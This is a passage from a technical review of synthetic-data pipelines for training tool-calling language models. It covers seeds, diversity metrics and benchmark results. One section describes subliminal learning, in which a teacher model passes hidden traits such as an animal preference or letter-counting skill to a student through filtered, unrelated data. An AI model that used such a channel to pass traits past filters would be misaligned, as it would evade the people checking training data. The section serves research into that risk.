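Incomplete requests are easier to produce when the request is generated before the function call. In ToolAlpaca, one model plays the user, another the assistant and a third the tool. If the user's request leaves out the city, the assistant can ask for it, and the exchange becomes part of the training example. When a call with all its arguments is generated first, nothing prompts the generator to leave any of them out of the request.

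Some pipelines combine features of both orders. MCP-Flow's generator writes the request first, but slot filling adds all the required values to it before GPT-4o writes the call. GPT-4o is also given the tool to use, so few errors are possible in that step.

### Hiding steps from the request

In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the reliability of starting with the call while making the requests less literal. Their pipeline, DiGiT-TC, needs only tool specifications, and a model generates the tool results. In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) place DiGiT-TC in an emerging group of pipelines that work from specifications alone rather than running live tools or building a simulated environment.

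The main idea is that people often state a goal and leave out the steps. "Book the cheapest flight from Rome to Paris tomorrow" requires a search that the user doesn't mention. Crouse and colleagues call this an implicit call, and they produce such requests as follows:

1. The generator receives a set of tools and a description of a fictional user, and writes a series of calls. A call can refer to the result of an earlier one, as when a booking uses a flight number from a search.
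2. A program keeps the largest group of connected calls and drops the rest. If the generator added a weather check that has no link to the booking, it disappears.
3. The program randomly selects some of the calls that supply values to later ones, and marks them as hidden.
4. The generator writes a request for the remaining calls without mentioning the hidden ones.
5. A model reads the request and the specifications and writes the calls again. The pipeline keeps the example only if all the argument values from the original calls reappear, and it uses the new calls as training data.

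The last step is called back-translation. Before it, a filter removes requests that still go through the calls in order. The filter uses Kendall's τ_b, which measures how far two orderings agree. It compares the position of each argument value in the request with whether the value belongs to a hidden or a visible call. For every pair of values, the two orderings agree, disagree or tie. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree, and X₀ and Y₀ pairs tie in the first and second ordering, then

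τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + X₀)(C + D + Y₀)).

τ_b lies between −1 and 1, and the pipeline drops the request if τ_b is positive. Suppose the hidden search, which has to run first, contains "Rome", "Paris" and "tomorrow", and the visible booking contains "window" as the preferred seat. In "Find flights from Rome to Paris tomorrow and book a window seat on the cheapest", all three search values come before the booking value, which matches the order of the calls, so C is 3 and D is 0. The other three pairs tie because both values belong to the search. This gives τ_b = 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71, so the pipeline drops the request. "Book me a window seat on the cheapest flight from Rome to Paris tomorrow" puts the booking value first and scores −0.71, so the pipeline keeps it.

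Crouse and colleagues found that they needed both the filter and the instruction not to mention hidden calls. Without the filter, the generator often spelled out every step despite the instruction. With the filter but no instruction, some requests no longer matched their calls. In one example, the user asked only for the ID of the latest post on a social media account, but the calls looked up the post and then deleted it.

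The hidden calls are not always searches. In 43% of the conversations, the first call had some other purpose, such as calculating an expense or creating a blank business card before adding text to it.

Student models were trained on 2,000 examples from different versions of the pipeline and tested on the multi-turn section of BFCL to measure what each component of the pipeline contributes.

| Version | Score |
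|---|---|
| Complete pipeline | 28.5% |
| Without back-translation | 25.4% |
| Without hidden calls | 24.5% |
| Without simulated errors | 23.8% |

Literal requests therefore lower the student's score by about four points, slightly more than skipping the check that request and calls match does. Each version has only one score, so the order of the last three rows means little. Back-translation is not a fully independent check, because the published prompt gives the model a list of elements that the new calls must include.

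Calls written first are complete, and the simulated errors in the last row compensate for this. In one type of error, a model removes some values from a finished request, then writes the assistant's question about them and the user's answer. For example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car, and the assistant has to ask for the down payment and loan length.

The full 5,000-example dataset cost about $75 to generate with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Training on it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 9.3% to 35.5% on the same part of BFCL. On τ-bench, which tests models in conversations with simulated customers, the score rose from 6% to 15% for retail but fell from 26% to 23% for airlines. Crouse and colleagues did not use the same model to generate data in the opposite order, so these results do not show how much of the gain comes from writing the call first. They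 expect methods with access to a realistic working environment to do better than theirs.

### Choosing tools that belong together

All of this assumes that the tools in a prompt can be combined. If a pipeline draws them at random, it may pair get_weather with a function that resizes images, and hardly any sensible request needs both. ToolBench relies partly on the marketplace's own groupings. According to *ToolOmni* (2026), some ToolBench requests need several tools from the same category. Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT a long list of tools and asked it to pick some that fit together, but only 586 of their 10,000 examples with several tools contain a call that uses another call's result.

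Wang, Zeng and colleagues instead built a graph in which every tool is a point and a line joins tools that are likely to be useful together. They represent each parameter and each returned value by its name and description, for instance "Date: Departure date, format as dd/mm/yyyy", and convert this text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The similarity of two vectors p and q is the cosine of the angle between them:

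cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖).

Two tools are connected if the similarity between any parameter of one and any parameter of the other exceeds 0.82. A weather function with a "location" parameter and a booking function with a "destination" parameter may be connected, for example, and both are useful for a trip. Tools are also connected if a value that one returns is similar enough to a parameter of the other. For instance, a calendar function that returns a meeting's location can supply the destination for a navigation function.

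To choose a set of tools, a program starts at a random tool in a graph, moves to a random neighbor, and continues until it has enough different tools. As published, the procedure would run forever if it reached a tool whose neighbors were all in the set already, so a working version needs a rule for that case. GPT-4 then plans a conversation around the chosen tools, including some small talk, and models playing the user, the assistant and the tools act it out, with the request still coming before the call.

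To test the graph, Wang, Zeng and colleagues generated 8,000 dialogues with it and another 8,000 with randomly chosen tools, planning the conversations in both cases. The graph made the wording more varied, raising the share of distinct three-word sequences from 0.34 to 0.49. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set. Using the graph raised the score on the second version of BFCL only from 81.6% to 82.6%. It raised the score more, from 38.5% to 46.7%, on a part of another test, API-Bank, in which the model must search for a suitable tool and then call it. This is probably because connected tools produce more examples in which one call leads to the next.

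The graph does not record why two tools are connected. A flight search and a weather function both take a city, so a user might want both, but neither needs the other's result. A booking, however, needs the result of a search. The program treats both kinds of connection alike, so GPT-4 has to distinguish them when it plans the conversation.

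## What do seed examples pass on to the generated data, and what do they not control?

While the tool specifications largely set the subject of a new request, the seeds show what a finished example should look like. A generator writes a new example d by sampling from the distribution

p_θ(d | I, T, s₁, …, sₖ),

where I stands for the written instructions, T for the tool specifications, s₁ to sₖ for the seeds and θ for the generator's weights. Developers can change everything after the bar from one prompt to the next, while θ stays the same. Seeds can therefore make some examples much more likely than others, but the habits that the generator acquired in its own training are present in every prompt.

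### What the generator picks up from an example

If the seed is the request about an umbrella in Paris, with its call to get_weather, the generator can pick up the format, a JSON object with a name and arguments, and the subject, travel and weather. It can also pick up the low difficulty, since the request needs only one call and contains every required value. It can imitate the casual tone and the way the user asks without mentioning a forecast. It can also learn part of the standard for a good answer, because the call leaves out the temperature unit, which the user did not ask for.

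Self-Instruct relied on its seeds to convey both subjects and good answers, and also measured how closely they resembled the test instructions. The average ROUGE-L similarity between a seed and the closest test instruction was 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions and 0.34 for the everyday instructions, so the fine-tuned model was mostly tested on tasks unlike the seeds.

An example does not show which of its features matter. The umbrella seed fits the rule "copy the day from the request", but it also fits "always write tomorrow". A second seed with "today" rules out the second rule. The generator can also copy an omission, as happened with Honovich and colleagues' weakest seed set. Complete requests, however many there are, do not show the generator what to do when a request is incomplete.

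### Human standards in a function-calling seed

This matters because some of the most important standards for function calling only come into play when something is missing or risky. A specification lists the required parameters, but it usually does not cover what the assistant should do if the user leaves one out, or which actions need the user's approval. Someone has to decide this, and a seed can carry the decision. For the travel assistant, four such seeds might look like this:

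| Standard | Request | Response in the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Take arguments only from what the user said | Find a flight from Rome to Paris tomorrow. | A search with these three values and no invented airline |
| Ask when a required value is missing | Find me a flight from Rome to Paris. | A question about the date |
| Make no call when no tool fits | Cancel my hotel in Lyon. | A reply that the available tools cannot do this |
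| Confirm before an irreversible action | Book the cheapest one. | The flight and its price, with a request for approval before the booking |

In longer conversations, arguments can also come from earlier results.

Suppose search_flights requires an origin, a destination and a date, and someone writes this seed in a hurry:

```json
{
  "query": "Find me a flight from Rome to Paris.",
  "answer": {"name": "search_flights",
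             "arguments": {"from": "Rome", "to": "Paris", "date": "2026-12-12"}}
}
```

The user never mentioned December 12. The call still has the right format and would return real flights, so it is easy to overlook the fault. A generator that follows the seed might then produce examples like these for other tools:

| Request | Invented argument |
|---|---|
| Find me a hotel in Lisbon. | A check-in date of December 12 |
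| Reserve a table at an Italian restaurant tonight. | A party of two |
| Change some dollars into yen. | An amount of 100 |

The details differ, but the fault is the same each time, and consistent faults are the kind that a student learns. The corrected seed replaces the call with a question:

```json
{
  "query": "Find me a flight from Rome to Paris.",
  "answer": "What day would you like to fly?"
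}
```

In a seed with several turns, the user would then give the date and the assistant would make the call. It also helps to include a seed in which only an optional value, such as the temperature unit, is missing and the assistant makes the call right away. Otherwise, the generator may produce examples in which the assistant asks for every missing value.

### When2Call: teaching a model when not to call

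*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides a test and a training set for such decisions. It has four types of answer: a direct answer in text, a tool call, a follow-up question, and a statement that the assistant cannot answer. Every request in the test needs a tool, so a direct answer always counts as wrong.

The test starts from human-written requests in the second version of BFCL, and the training set starts from Liu and colleagues' APIGen data. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the company Mistral AI, did all the generation. It first sorted out requests that a knowledgeable model could answer without a tool, such as a question about the atomic number of oxygen. The pipeline then used each remaining request in up to three ways:

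1. It kept the request unchanged, with the original call as the correct answer.
2. A program picked one required parameter, and Mixtral rewrote the request without that value and wrote a question asking for it. The program skipped tools with only one required parameter, because removing it would leave an almost empty request.
3. Mixtral read the tool's specification and wrote a related request that the tool could not fulfill, along with a reply saying so.

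Mixtral also wrote wrong answers of the other types for each request. The published prompts for rewriting requests and writing answers contain rules instead of worked examples. One rule is that Mixtral must not replace a removed value with a phrase such as "a specific date". Ross and colleagues got the best results by splitting the work into small steps and giving Mixtral a detailed list of mistakes to avoid.

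That list came from repeated inspection. After each change to the prompts, they read 50 examples of each type, about a tenth of the data, and revised the prompts again. They used a checklist of all the errors they had noticed in early versions, such as follow-up questions about the output format or rewritten requests with no information missing.

The paper reports that 94% of the answers and 82% of the questions in the final version were good. But it lists 3 faults in 150 answers and 9 in 100 questions, which would make 98% and 91% if no item had two faults. The lower percentages appear to come from dividing by 50, the size of the single group that contained all the faults of each kind. Elsewhere the paper gives 92% for questions.

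All nine faulty questions were among those meant to be unanswerable. Four referred to something as if the user had already mentioned it, three could be partly answered without a tool, and two were vague. The 50 questions with a missing value had no faults, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true error rate of up to about 6%. Removing a named value seems to be much easier for a model than inventing a request that lies just outside what a tool can do.

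The three faulty answers asked the user to confirm values already given. This is a fault in a weather request, but an assistant should do it before buying a nonrefundable ticket. A developer who applied this checklist to bookings would remove the examples that teach confirmation. The seeds or rules therefore have to distinguish actions the user can undo from those the user can't.

Ross and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways. The baseline used existing tool-calling data, including APIGen. The second version added the When2Call examples. For the third, they gave the baseline preference training, in which the model learns to rate a correct answer above a wrong one.

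| Training | Called a tool although a required value was missing | Called a tool when that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | 69% | 97% |
| With When2Call examples | 27% | 88% |
| With preference training on When2Call | 24% | 77% |

The baseline usually did what the faulty flight seed does. The new data greatly reduced this behavior, but also made the student less likely to call a tool when it should. The test probably exaggerates that drop, because it compares the probabilities of prewritten answers instead of letting the model write its own. On the single-turn calls in BFCL's second version, the preference-trained model scored 62.5%, about the same as the baseline's 62.2%, while the version with added examples fell to 57.5%. With a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, both methods lowered the BFCL score, by 6.2 and 3.9 points. Examples can evidently teach a model when not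 to call a tool, but the student may hold back too often unless the data also include cases where it should call one.

### Putting the standard into words

When2Call's rules came from people reading hundreds of examples. Two other methods have a model work out from the seeds what makes them good.

PSI, the method in *Evolution without Large Models*, uses a large model to turn a seed set into written principles that guide a smaller model. The smaller model first writes a modest number of examples, which reveal its typical mistakes. A program draws ten random sets of ten examples, and GPT-3.5 reviews each set and notes how to improve it. Many of these notes overlap, so the program groups similar ones and GPT-3.5 condenses each group into a single principle. The smaller model then generates 20,000 examples with the principles in its prompt.

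The experiments used two generators with 7 and 8 billion parameters and two students with about 2 billion. Adding the principles raised the students' average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming by 0.9 to 2.7 points. In one case the average rose from 37.0 to 38.9, close to the 39.1 that the student reached with data from GPT-4. The gains look smaller when the students are compared with the untrained models. One student averaged 40.2 before this training, and its two PSI versions scored 40.1 and 41.0.

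Three people also spent four hours writing principles from 1,000 examples. The automatic principles did better than theirs in six of eight comparisons, but no difference exceeded 2.4 points. The principles did not help when a model with 2 billion parameters generated the data, perhaps because the model was too weak to follow them.

PSI is attractive for function calling because the large model reads only a small set of examples, which a company can anonymize, and the small model can run on the company's own machines with its internal tool specifications. However, the experiments did not include tool use, and the published principles are very general. One begins "Ensure clear and relevant inputs", and the most relevant to the missing date is a warning against "unsupported assumptions or hallucinations". A developer who already knows the rule can simply write "If a required value is missing,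 ask for it" in the prompt.

In the other method, the generator itself reasons about the seeds before it writes. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, show it two seeds and ask it to list what they have in common, make a plan, and write one new task. They draw both seeds from the same category, since combining a storytelling task with a coding task would probably produce an unnatural one. For mathematics and science, the generator writes a new question of similar difficulty and solves it step by step.

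| Method, before filtering | Mathematics and science | Following general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Self-Instruct | 42.7 | 47.4 |
| Self-Instruct with reasoning for the answers only | 49.5 | – |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.0 | 53.9 |

These are the students' average scores after training on 5,000 generated tasks. In mathematics and science, 6.8 of the 10.3 points gained came from working out the answers more carefully, and the other 3.5 came from reasoning while writing the questions. The 6.5-point gain in instruction following is better evidence that planning helps, because the generator wrote no answers for those tasks. Filtering raised the scores further, to 57.2 and 54.7.

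Yu and colleagues did not test function calls either. For function calling, the generator might be given two seeds in which the assistant asks for a missing value, a flight date in one and a hotel's location in the other. The method could help if the generator listed asking for the missing value as the common element, but it might just as well list travel and write another travel request with nothing missing. Because the generator writes out its list, a developer can read it and see which feature the generator identified.

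### The generator's own habits

Different generators produce data with different effects, even with identical instructions. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more considerate of animals by training it on synthetic reports, memos and articles. A template combined a fixed message about animal welfare with randomly chosen institutions, subjects and document types. They gave this template to three generators, trained Llama on 1,000 documents from each, and tested it on 26 questions about situations that affect animals.

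| Generator | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.4% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% |

Gemini's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh hypothesize that models built for speed or mathematical reasoning may give less weight to ethical nuance. Another possible explanation is that the judge that graded the students' answers, which was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, favored answers that resembled its own writing. The comparison has limited bearing on seeds, because the template contained instructions but no finished documents to imitate.

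Still, it fits what happened with general instructions, where Alpaca picked up its generator's tendency to give short answers. In function calling, a generator may overuse certain cities, fill in optional arguments that nobody mentioned, or make every user sound polite. Seeds can counteract such a tendency, but the developer has to notice it first and then write examples that clearly differ from it.

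### Subliminal learning

Generated data can pass some of the generator's traits to the student even when a reader can't see those traits in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discards every output that contains anything other than numbers in the right format. The researchers then train a student model on the remaining sequences, without the cat instruction, and the student often names the cat as its favorite animal.

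The effect generally depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning both started from the same trained weights. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original experiments. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. After training on data from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, the Qwen student chose the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

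The proposed mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one (the student) to imitate the other (the teacher) tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. So if the teacher's weights have shifted toward a preference for cats, the student's tend to shift that way too. If the models start from different weights, there is no reason to expect the two directions to match.

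A student can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal even when the two models have different bases, but the effect is usually weak. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and counted how many showed a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% did, and the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

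Researchers also disagree about which training methods produce the effect. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA, a common method that saves memory by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by showing that training all the weights also passes on the preference when there is far more data. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that updated all its weights. This is relevant to self-instruct pipelines, which often produce large datasets and train students with LoRA.

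Nief and colleagues' other main finding still makes the effect look fragile. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instructions. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test included the same instructions, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the original 8.9%.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary answers, which are much closer to an assistant's training data than number sequences are. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions from Alpaca, after a filter had removed anything about letters or spelling. Training on these answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a version of the experiment with weaker transfer, the student reached 44.1%,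 while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%.

None of these experiments used function calls. The original Self-Instruct meets the main condition because the generator and student are the same model, but an unmodified generator has no special trait to pass on to its copy. The risk is greater when developers first fine-tune a model to be a better generator and then train a fresh copy of the same base on its output. If the fine-tuning also made the generator more likely to guess missing values, the student might become more likely to guess them too, even if a filter removed every example with a guessed value. Using a generator from another model family should weaken this effect, but it does not remove habits visible in the text. Feng and colleagues point to experiments in which a preference passed between model families through filtered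 answers to ordinary instructions. Careful readers could often still find traces of that preference in the data.

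## How much do the quality, number and variety of seeds matter?

Developers have little control over a generator's tendencies, but they can decide how many seeds to write, how carefully to check them and how varied to make them. The early work on general instructions gives only partial guidance. Wang, Kordi and colleagues expected more diverse seeds to produce better data, but they used the same 175 seeds throughout. Honovich and colleagues compared five seed sets, and the weakest lowered the student model's score by more than four points.

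Later experiments vary the seeds more systematically. Most of them concern mathematics or general text, not function calling, and they do not all use seeds for the same purpose.

### Seven datasets from seven to 740 seeds

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, ran a controlled experiment with GSM8K, about 8,800 school mathematics problems written by people. They took a small share of the 7,400 training problems as seeds and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each seed many times. They made more rewrites per seed when they used fewer seeds, so all seven datasets had about 7,400 problems.

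| Share of training problems used | Seeds (approximate) | Rewrites per seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 999 |
| 0.2% | 15 | 499 |
| 0.5% | 37 | 199 |
| 1% | 74 | 99 |
| 2% | 148 | 49 |
| 5% | 370 | 19 |
| 10% | 740 | 9 |

A rewrite changes a problem's names, setting and numbers but keeps its structure. In a sample from the prompt, a problem about selling clips in April and May becomes one about selling packs of gum in September and October. GPT-5.2 then solved each new problem step by step, and GPT-5.4 adjusted the numbers when the answer was not a positive whole number.

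Each student was a fresh copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, fine-tuned on one dataset and evaluated on GSM8K's 1,300 test problems. Accuracy rose with the number of seeds, although the amount of training data stayed the same. A student with 3 billion parameters showed the same trend.

### Measuring fidelity and diversity

Wang, Manole and colleagues scored each dataset on fidelity and diversity to find out what distinguished the better ones. They first converted every text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Fidelity measures how close the generated texts are to a reference set of good examples, and diversity measures how evenly the generated texts cover that set.

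Let x₁ to xₙ be the generated texts, r₁ to rₘ the reference texts, and d the distance between two of them. The average distance from a generated text to its nearest reference text is

N = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ d(xᵢ, rⱼ).

For diversity, the generated texts can't all go to whichever reference text is nearest. Each one has a weight of 1/n to give away, and each reference text must receive a weight of 1/m. The cheapest way of doing this has the cost

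W = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, rⱼ),

where γᵢⱼ is the weight that moves from xᵢ to rⱼ. This is the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two collections are. The two scores are then

fidelity = exp(−N/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ),

where κ is the average distance between two randomly drawn reference texts. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Diversity is 1 when covering the whole reference set costs no more than going to the nearest texts.

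In a toy example where all texts lie on a line, the reference set has a weather request at 0 and a flight request at 10. Two random draws are the same request half the time and 10 apart the other half, so κ is 5.

| Generated texts | Positions | N | W | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weather requests | 1 and 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| A weather and a flight request | 1 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
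| A weather and a flight request, both oddly worded | −4 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 1 |

The two weather requests are each close to a good example, so their fidelity is high. But half of their weight must move to the flight request at 10, which makes W much larger than N and lowers diversity.

For GSM8K, the reference set contained one rewrite of each training problem. Wang, Manole and colleagues left out the original problems because differences between human and machine style would have distorted the scores.

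### What the correlations mean

Across the seven datasets, diversity correlated very strongly with the student's accuracy (r = 0.97, p < 0.001). Fidelity did not correlate with accuracy to a statistically significant degree (r = −0.67, p = 0.099).

Fidelity may still matter. The same models wrote all seven datasets with the same prompts, from problems in the same collection, so Wang, Manole and colleagues expected similar fidelity in all of them and found it. Because fidelity hardly varied, the experiment cannot show what would happen if it dropped sharply. With only seven datasets, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. A proper test would keep the variety of the seeds constant and make some seeds worse.

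The fidelity score would also miss many of the faults that matter in function calling, because it measures closeness in meaning rather than correctness. For example, a flight search with an invented date is probably very close in meaning to one with the right date.

The diversity result is stronger, but the number of seeds and their variety changed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether 74 very different problems would do better than 740 similar ones. A rewrite stays close to its seed, so seven seeds can yield little more than seven kinds of problem, however many rewrites there are. A small seed set limits variety much less in Self-Instruct, where the generator is prompted for new tasks, as Honovich and colleagues showed with 15 seeds.

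The reference set and the test come from the same collection, so diversity here means coverage of problems like those in the test. For a travel assistant, the equivalent would be a broad sample of real requests with correct function calls, which developers rarely have.

A student trained on the reference set itself did better than one trained on the original GSM8K problems. Wang, Manole and colleagues take this as a sign that their process produces good data when the seeds are diverse enough. But each original problem had exactly one rewrite, so the two sets should be about equally varied. GPT-5.2's more explicit solutions may explain the difference instead.

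### Seeds that only set the standard

*DataEvolver* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer seeds because it used them to show what a finished example should look like. The subjects come from a large set of existing examples, the raw data, which the system reworks into better training data instead of inventing new tasks. A language model reads 20 handmade seeds and a sample of the raw data, then lists the required fields, format rules and quality criteria. It plans a series of processing steps, tries them on a small sample, compares the output with the seeds and revises the plan.

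Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 examples from each version of the system. They repeated the process with two more sets of 20 seeds and also tried a set of five.

| Test | Raw data | 20 seeds, range over three sets | 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 39.4 | 51.9–52.5 | 51.4 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 86.2 | 98.1–98.5 | 98.0 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 87.2 | 91.9–92.2 | 90.2 |
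| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.4 | 89.2–89.5 | 89.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 52.3 | 66.1–67.7 | 65.0 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 61.9 | 71.5–72.8 | 72.5 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 43.2 | 52.4–53.1 | 51.7 |

The student averaged 65.7 across the seven tests with raw data, 75.1 with the main set of 20 seeds and 74.0 with five. Five seeds therefore gave most of the benefit, but they did worse than all three sets of 20 on every test except Spider. The largest drop was on competition mathematics, where solutions vary more and five examples may not show enough of what a good solution requires.

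Changing the 20 seeds moved no score by more than 1.7 points. However, the paper describes the additional sets as "re-sampled from 20 seeds", so they may overlap with the main set. Entirely new seeds might make a larger difference.

Seeds from a related collection also worked. With seeds from GSM8K, the student scored 89.34 on GSM8K and 66.80 on MATH. With seeds from MATH, it scored 89.15 and 67.74. But the raw data included problems from both collections each time, so the student trained on competition mathematics even when the seeds came from GSM8K. The result shows that the standard for a good solution carries over from one kind of mathematics to another, but not that seeds about one subject can produce data about another.

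Function calling lies between these two experiments. Tool specifications supply much of the subject matter, as the raw data do in *DataEvolver*, which is probably why 18 seeds were enough for Gorilla's 1,645 functions. Of the seven tests, the database tests are the closest to function calling, because the student writes a command that software runs. On those tests, using the smaller set lowered scores by 0.2 and 1.1 points. But seeds or written rules still have to cover what the specifications leave open, such as how to handle a missing date, and adding seeds of other kinds will not help with that.

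### Good and poor source text

None of these experiments deliberately made the seeds worse. The closest comparison of good and poor starting material is in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025). DatologyAI sells data curation, and its system is called BeyondWeb. The study covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue huge amounts of text. It uses rephrasing rather than self-instruct, so a model rewrites existing web pages and gets no example tasks to imitate.

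Each student had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. For every student, half of the tokens were good web text, and the other half varied.

| Other half of the training text | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| Low-quality web text, unchanged | 45.6% |
| Low-quality web text, rephrased | 48.6% |
| High-quality web text, rephrased | 49.2% |

Rephrasing the poor text added 3.0 points, and rephrasing good text instead added only another 0.6. The good text was at a disadvantage, however, because it also made up the first half of the training data, so the student saw its content twice, while the poor text added new content. The "low-quality" text was a random sample of web pages, so it was not especially bad.

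Rephrasing can repair clumsy or badly organized writing, which probably explains why the source mattered so little, but it cannot recover a fact missing from the source. If a seed contains a flight search with an invented date, a generator can reword the request repeatedly and still leave the date unsupported. Honovich and colleagues' weak seed set is therefore better evidence on faulty seeds, although its fault was an omission rather than a wrong answer.

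### Choosing seeds deliberately

If variety matters this much, developers can select seeds for it instead of taking whatever examples they have. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, did this on a large scale for Infinity Instruct Subject, a dataset of about 1.5 million general instructions. They began with about 7 million existing instructions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT or GPT-4. A language model labeled each one with the skills and knowledge it requires, which gave 21,378 different labels after merging and cleaning. Du and colleagues then selected seeds by four rules:

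- **Rare:** the instruction has a label that appears fewer than 200 times. They also took a random 30% of instructions with labels that appear 200 to 500 times.
- **Complex:** it has more than four labels.
- **Hard to learn:** it is among the 50,000 instructions whose loss fell least when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a balanced sample.
- **Poorly predicted:** its loss under the original Llama 2 7B is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average. This rule added 200,000 instructions.

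These rules left about 1.2 million seeds. A stronger model made them more complex or specific, and later steps added instructions aimed at the student's weaknesses. The final dataset has little more than one new instruction per seed, compared with about 300 in Self-Instruct. Its variety therefore depends much more on the seeds, and much less on the generator, than Self-Instruct's does.

Llama 3 8B scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, after training on this dataset. It scored 22.7 after training on Magpie, another generated dataset, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 22.9. These scores do not show how much seed selection contributed, because the datasets also differ in size, generator and much else. The main results include no version with randomly chosen seeds.

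Du and colleagues also ran a fairer test of variety and difficulty. They trained Llama 3 8B separately on subsets of 20,000 generated instructions that differed in coverage and depth. They measured coverage by laying a grid over a two-dimensional map of the instructions' meanings and counting the cells that contained at least one instruction. Their measure of depth combined the number of labels with the base model's loss. Scores rose with both, and coverage seemed to matter somewhat more at this size. This fits the GSM8K result, although here the researchers varied the generated data, not the seeds.

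A developer of the travel assistant could use similar rules. Requests that no tool can fulfill are rare in most data, and a search followed by a booking is more complex than a single call. The developer could also spread the seeds out by grouping candidates by meaning and taking a few from each group. Grouping by meaning alone would put a complete flight request next to one without a date, and these need opposite responses, so it would be better to group by type of response as well. Seeds can also vary in their arguments as well as their wording, and *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) combines both kinds of variation.

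A model may have a high loss on an example because the task is difficult or because the answer is wrong. The flight search with the invented date would have a high loss, because nothing in the request makes December 12 likely. A developer who selects high-loss examples without checking them may end up with a seed set full of errors.

### Seed selection in function calling

*RODS* (2026) tests seed selection directly on function calling. It trains a small student model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and earns a reward for its progress. During training, the system looks for tasks at the edge of the student's ability, and a generator uses them as seeds for new variants.

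| Version | Average on BFCL V3 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 56.00 |
| Different generator | 55.25 |
| Tasks rewarded only as right or wrong | 52.75 |
| Randomly chosen seeds | 51.25 |

Choosing seeds at random lowered the score by 4.75 points, while replacing the generator, Qwen3-32B, with GLM-4.5-Air lowered it by only 0.75. The choice of seeds therefore mattered much more than the choice between these two generators.

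This is good evidence that seed selection can matter for function calling, but the method differs considerably from self-instruct. The system chooses new seeds as the student improves, whereas a self-instruct pipeline usually fixes them at the start. Difficulty also matters differently in reinforcement learning, because the student learns little from the rewards on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. In supervised fine-tuning, it can still learn from the correct answer to a task that it would always fail. The comparison doesn't show how many seeds a pipeline needs or what happens when some are wrong.

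*S³-R1* (2026) found a similar benefit for questions that require several searches, which are close to sequential function calls. Data generated from difficult seeds gave better results than data generated from randomly selected, easier ones. Skipping the final check of the generated data made results worse even with difficult seeds, which supports the caution about selecting for difficulty alone. The original examples were still needed, since a student trained only on the generated data made no progress.

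There is also some evidence that, as with the GSM8K rewrites, generating more examples from the same starting point eventually adds little that is new. *GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) generated one, five or ten dialogues for each of 1,000 tools, which it calls its seed set. The student's accuracy improved substantially from one to five dialogues per tool, but only modestly from five to ten.

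### When seeds or tools come from the test

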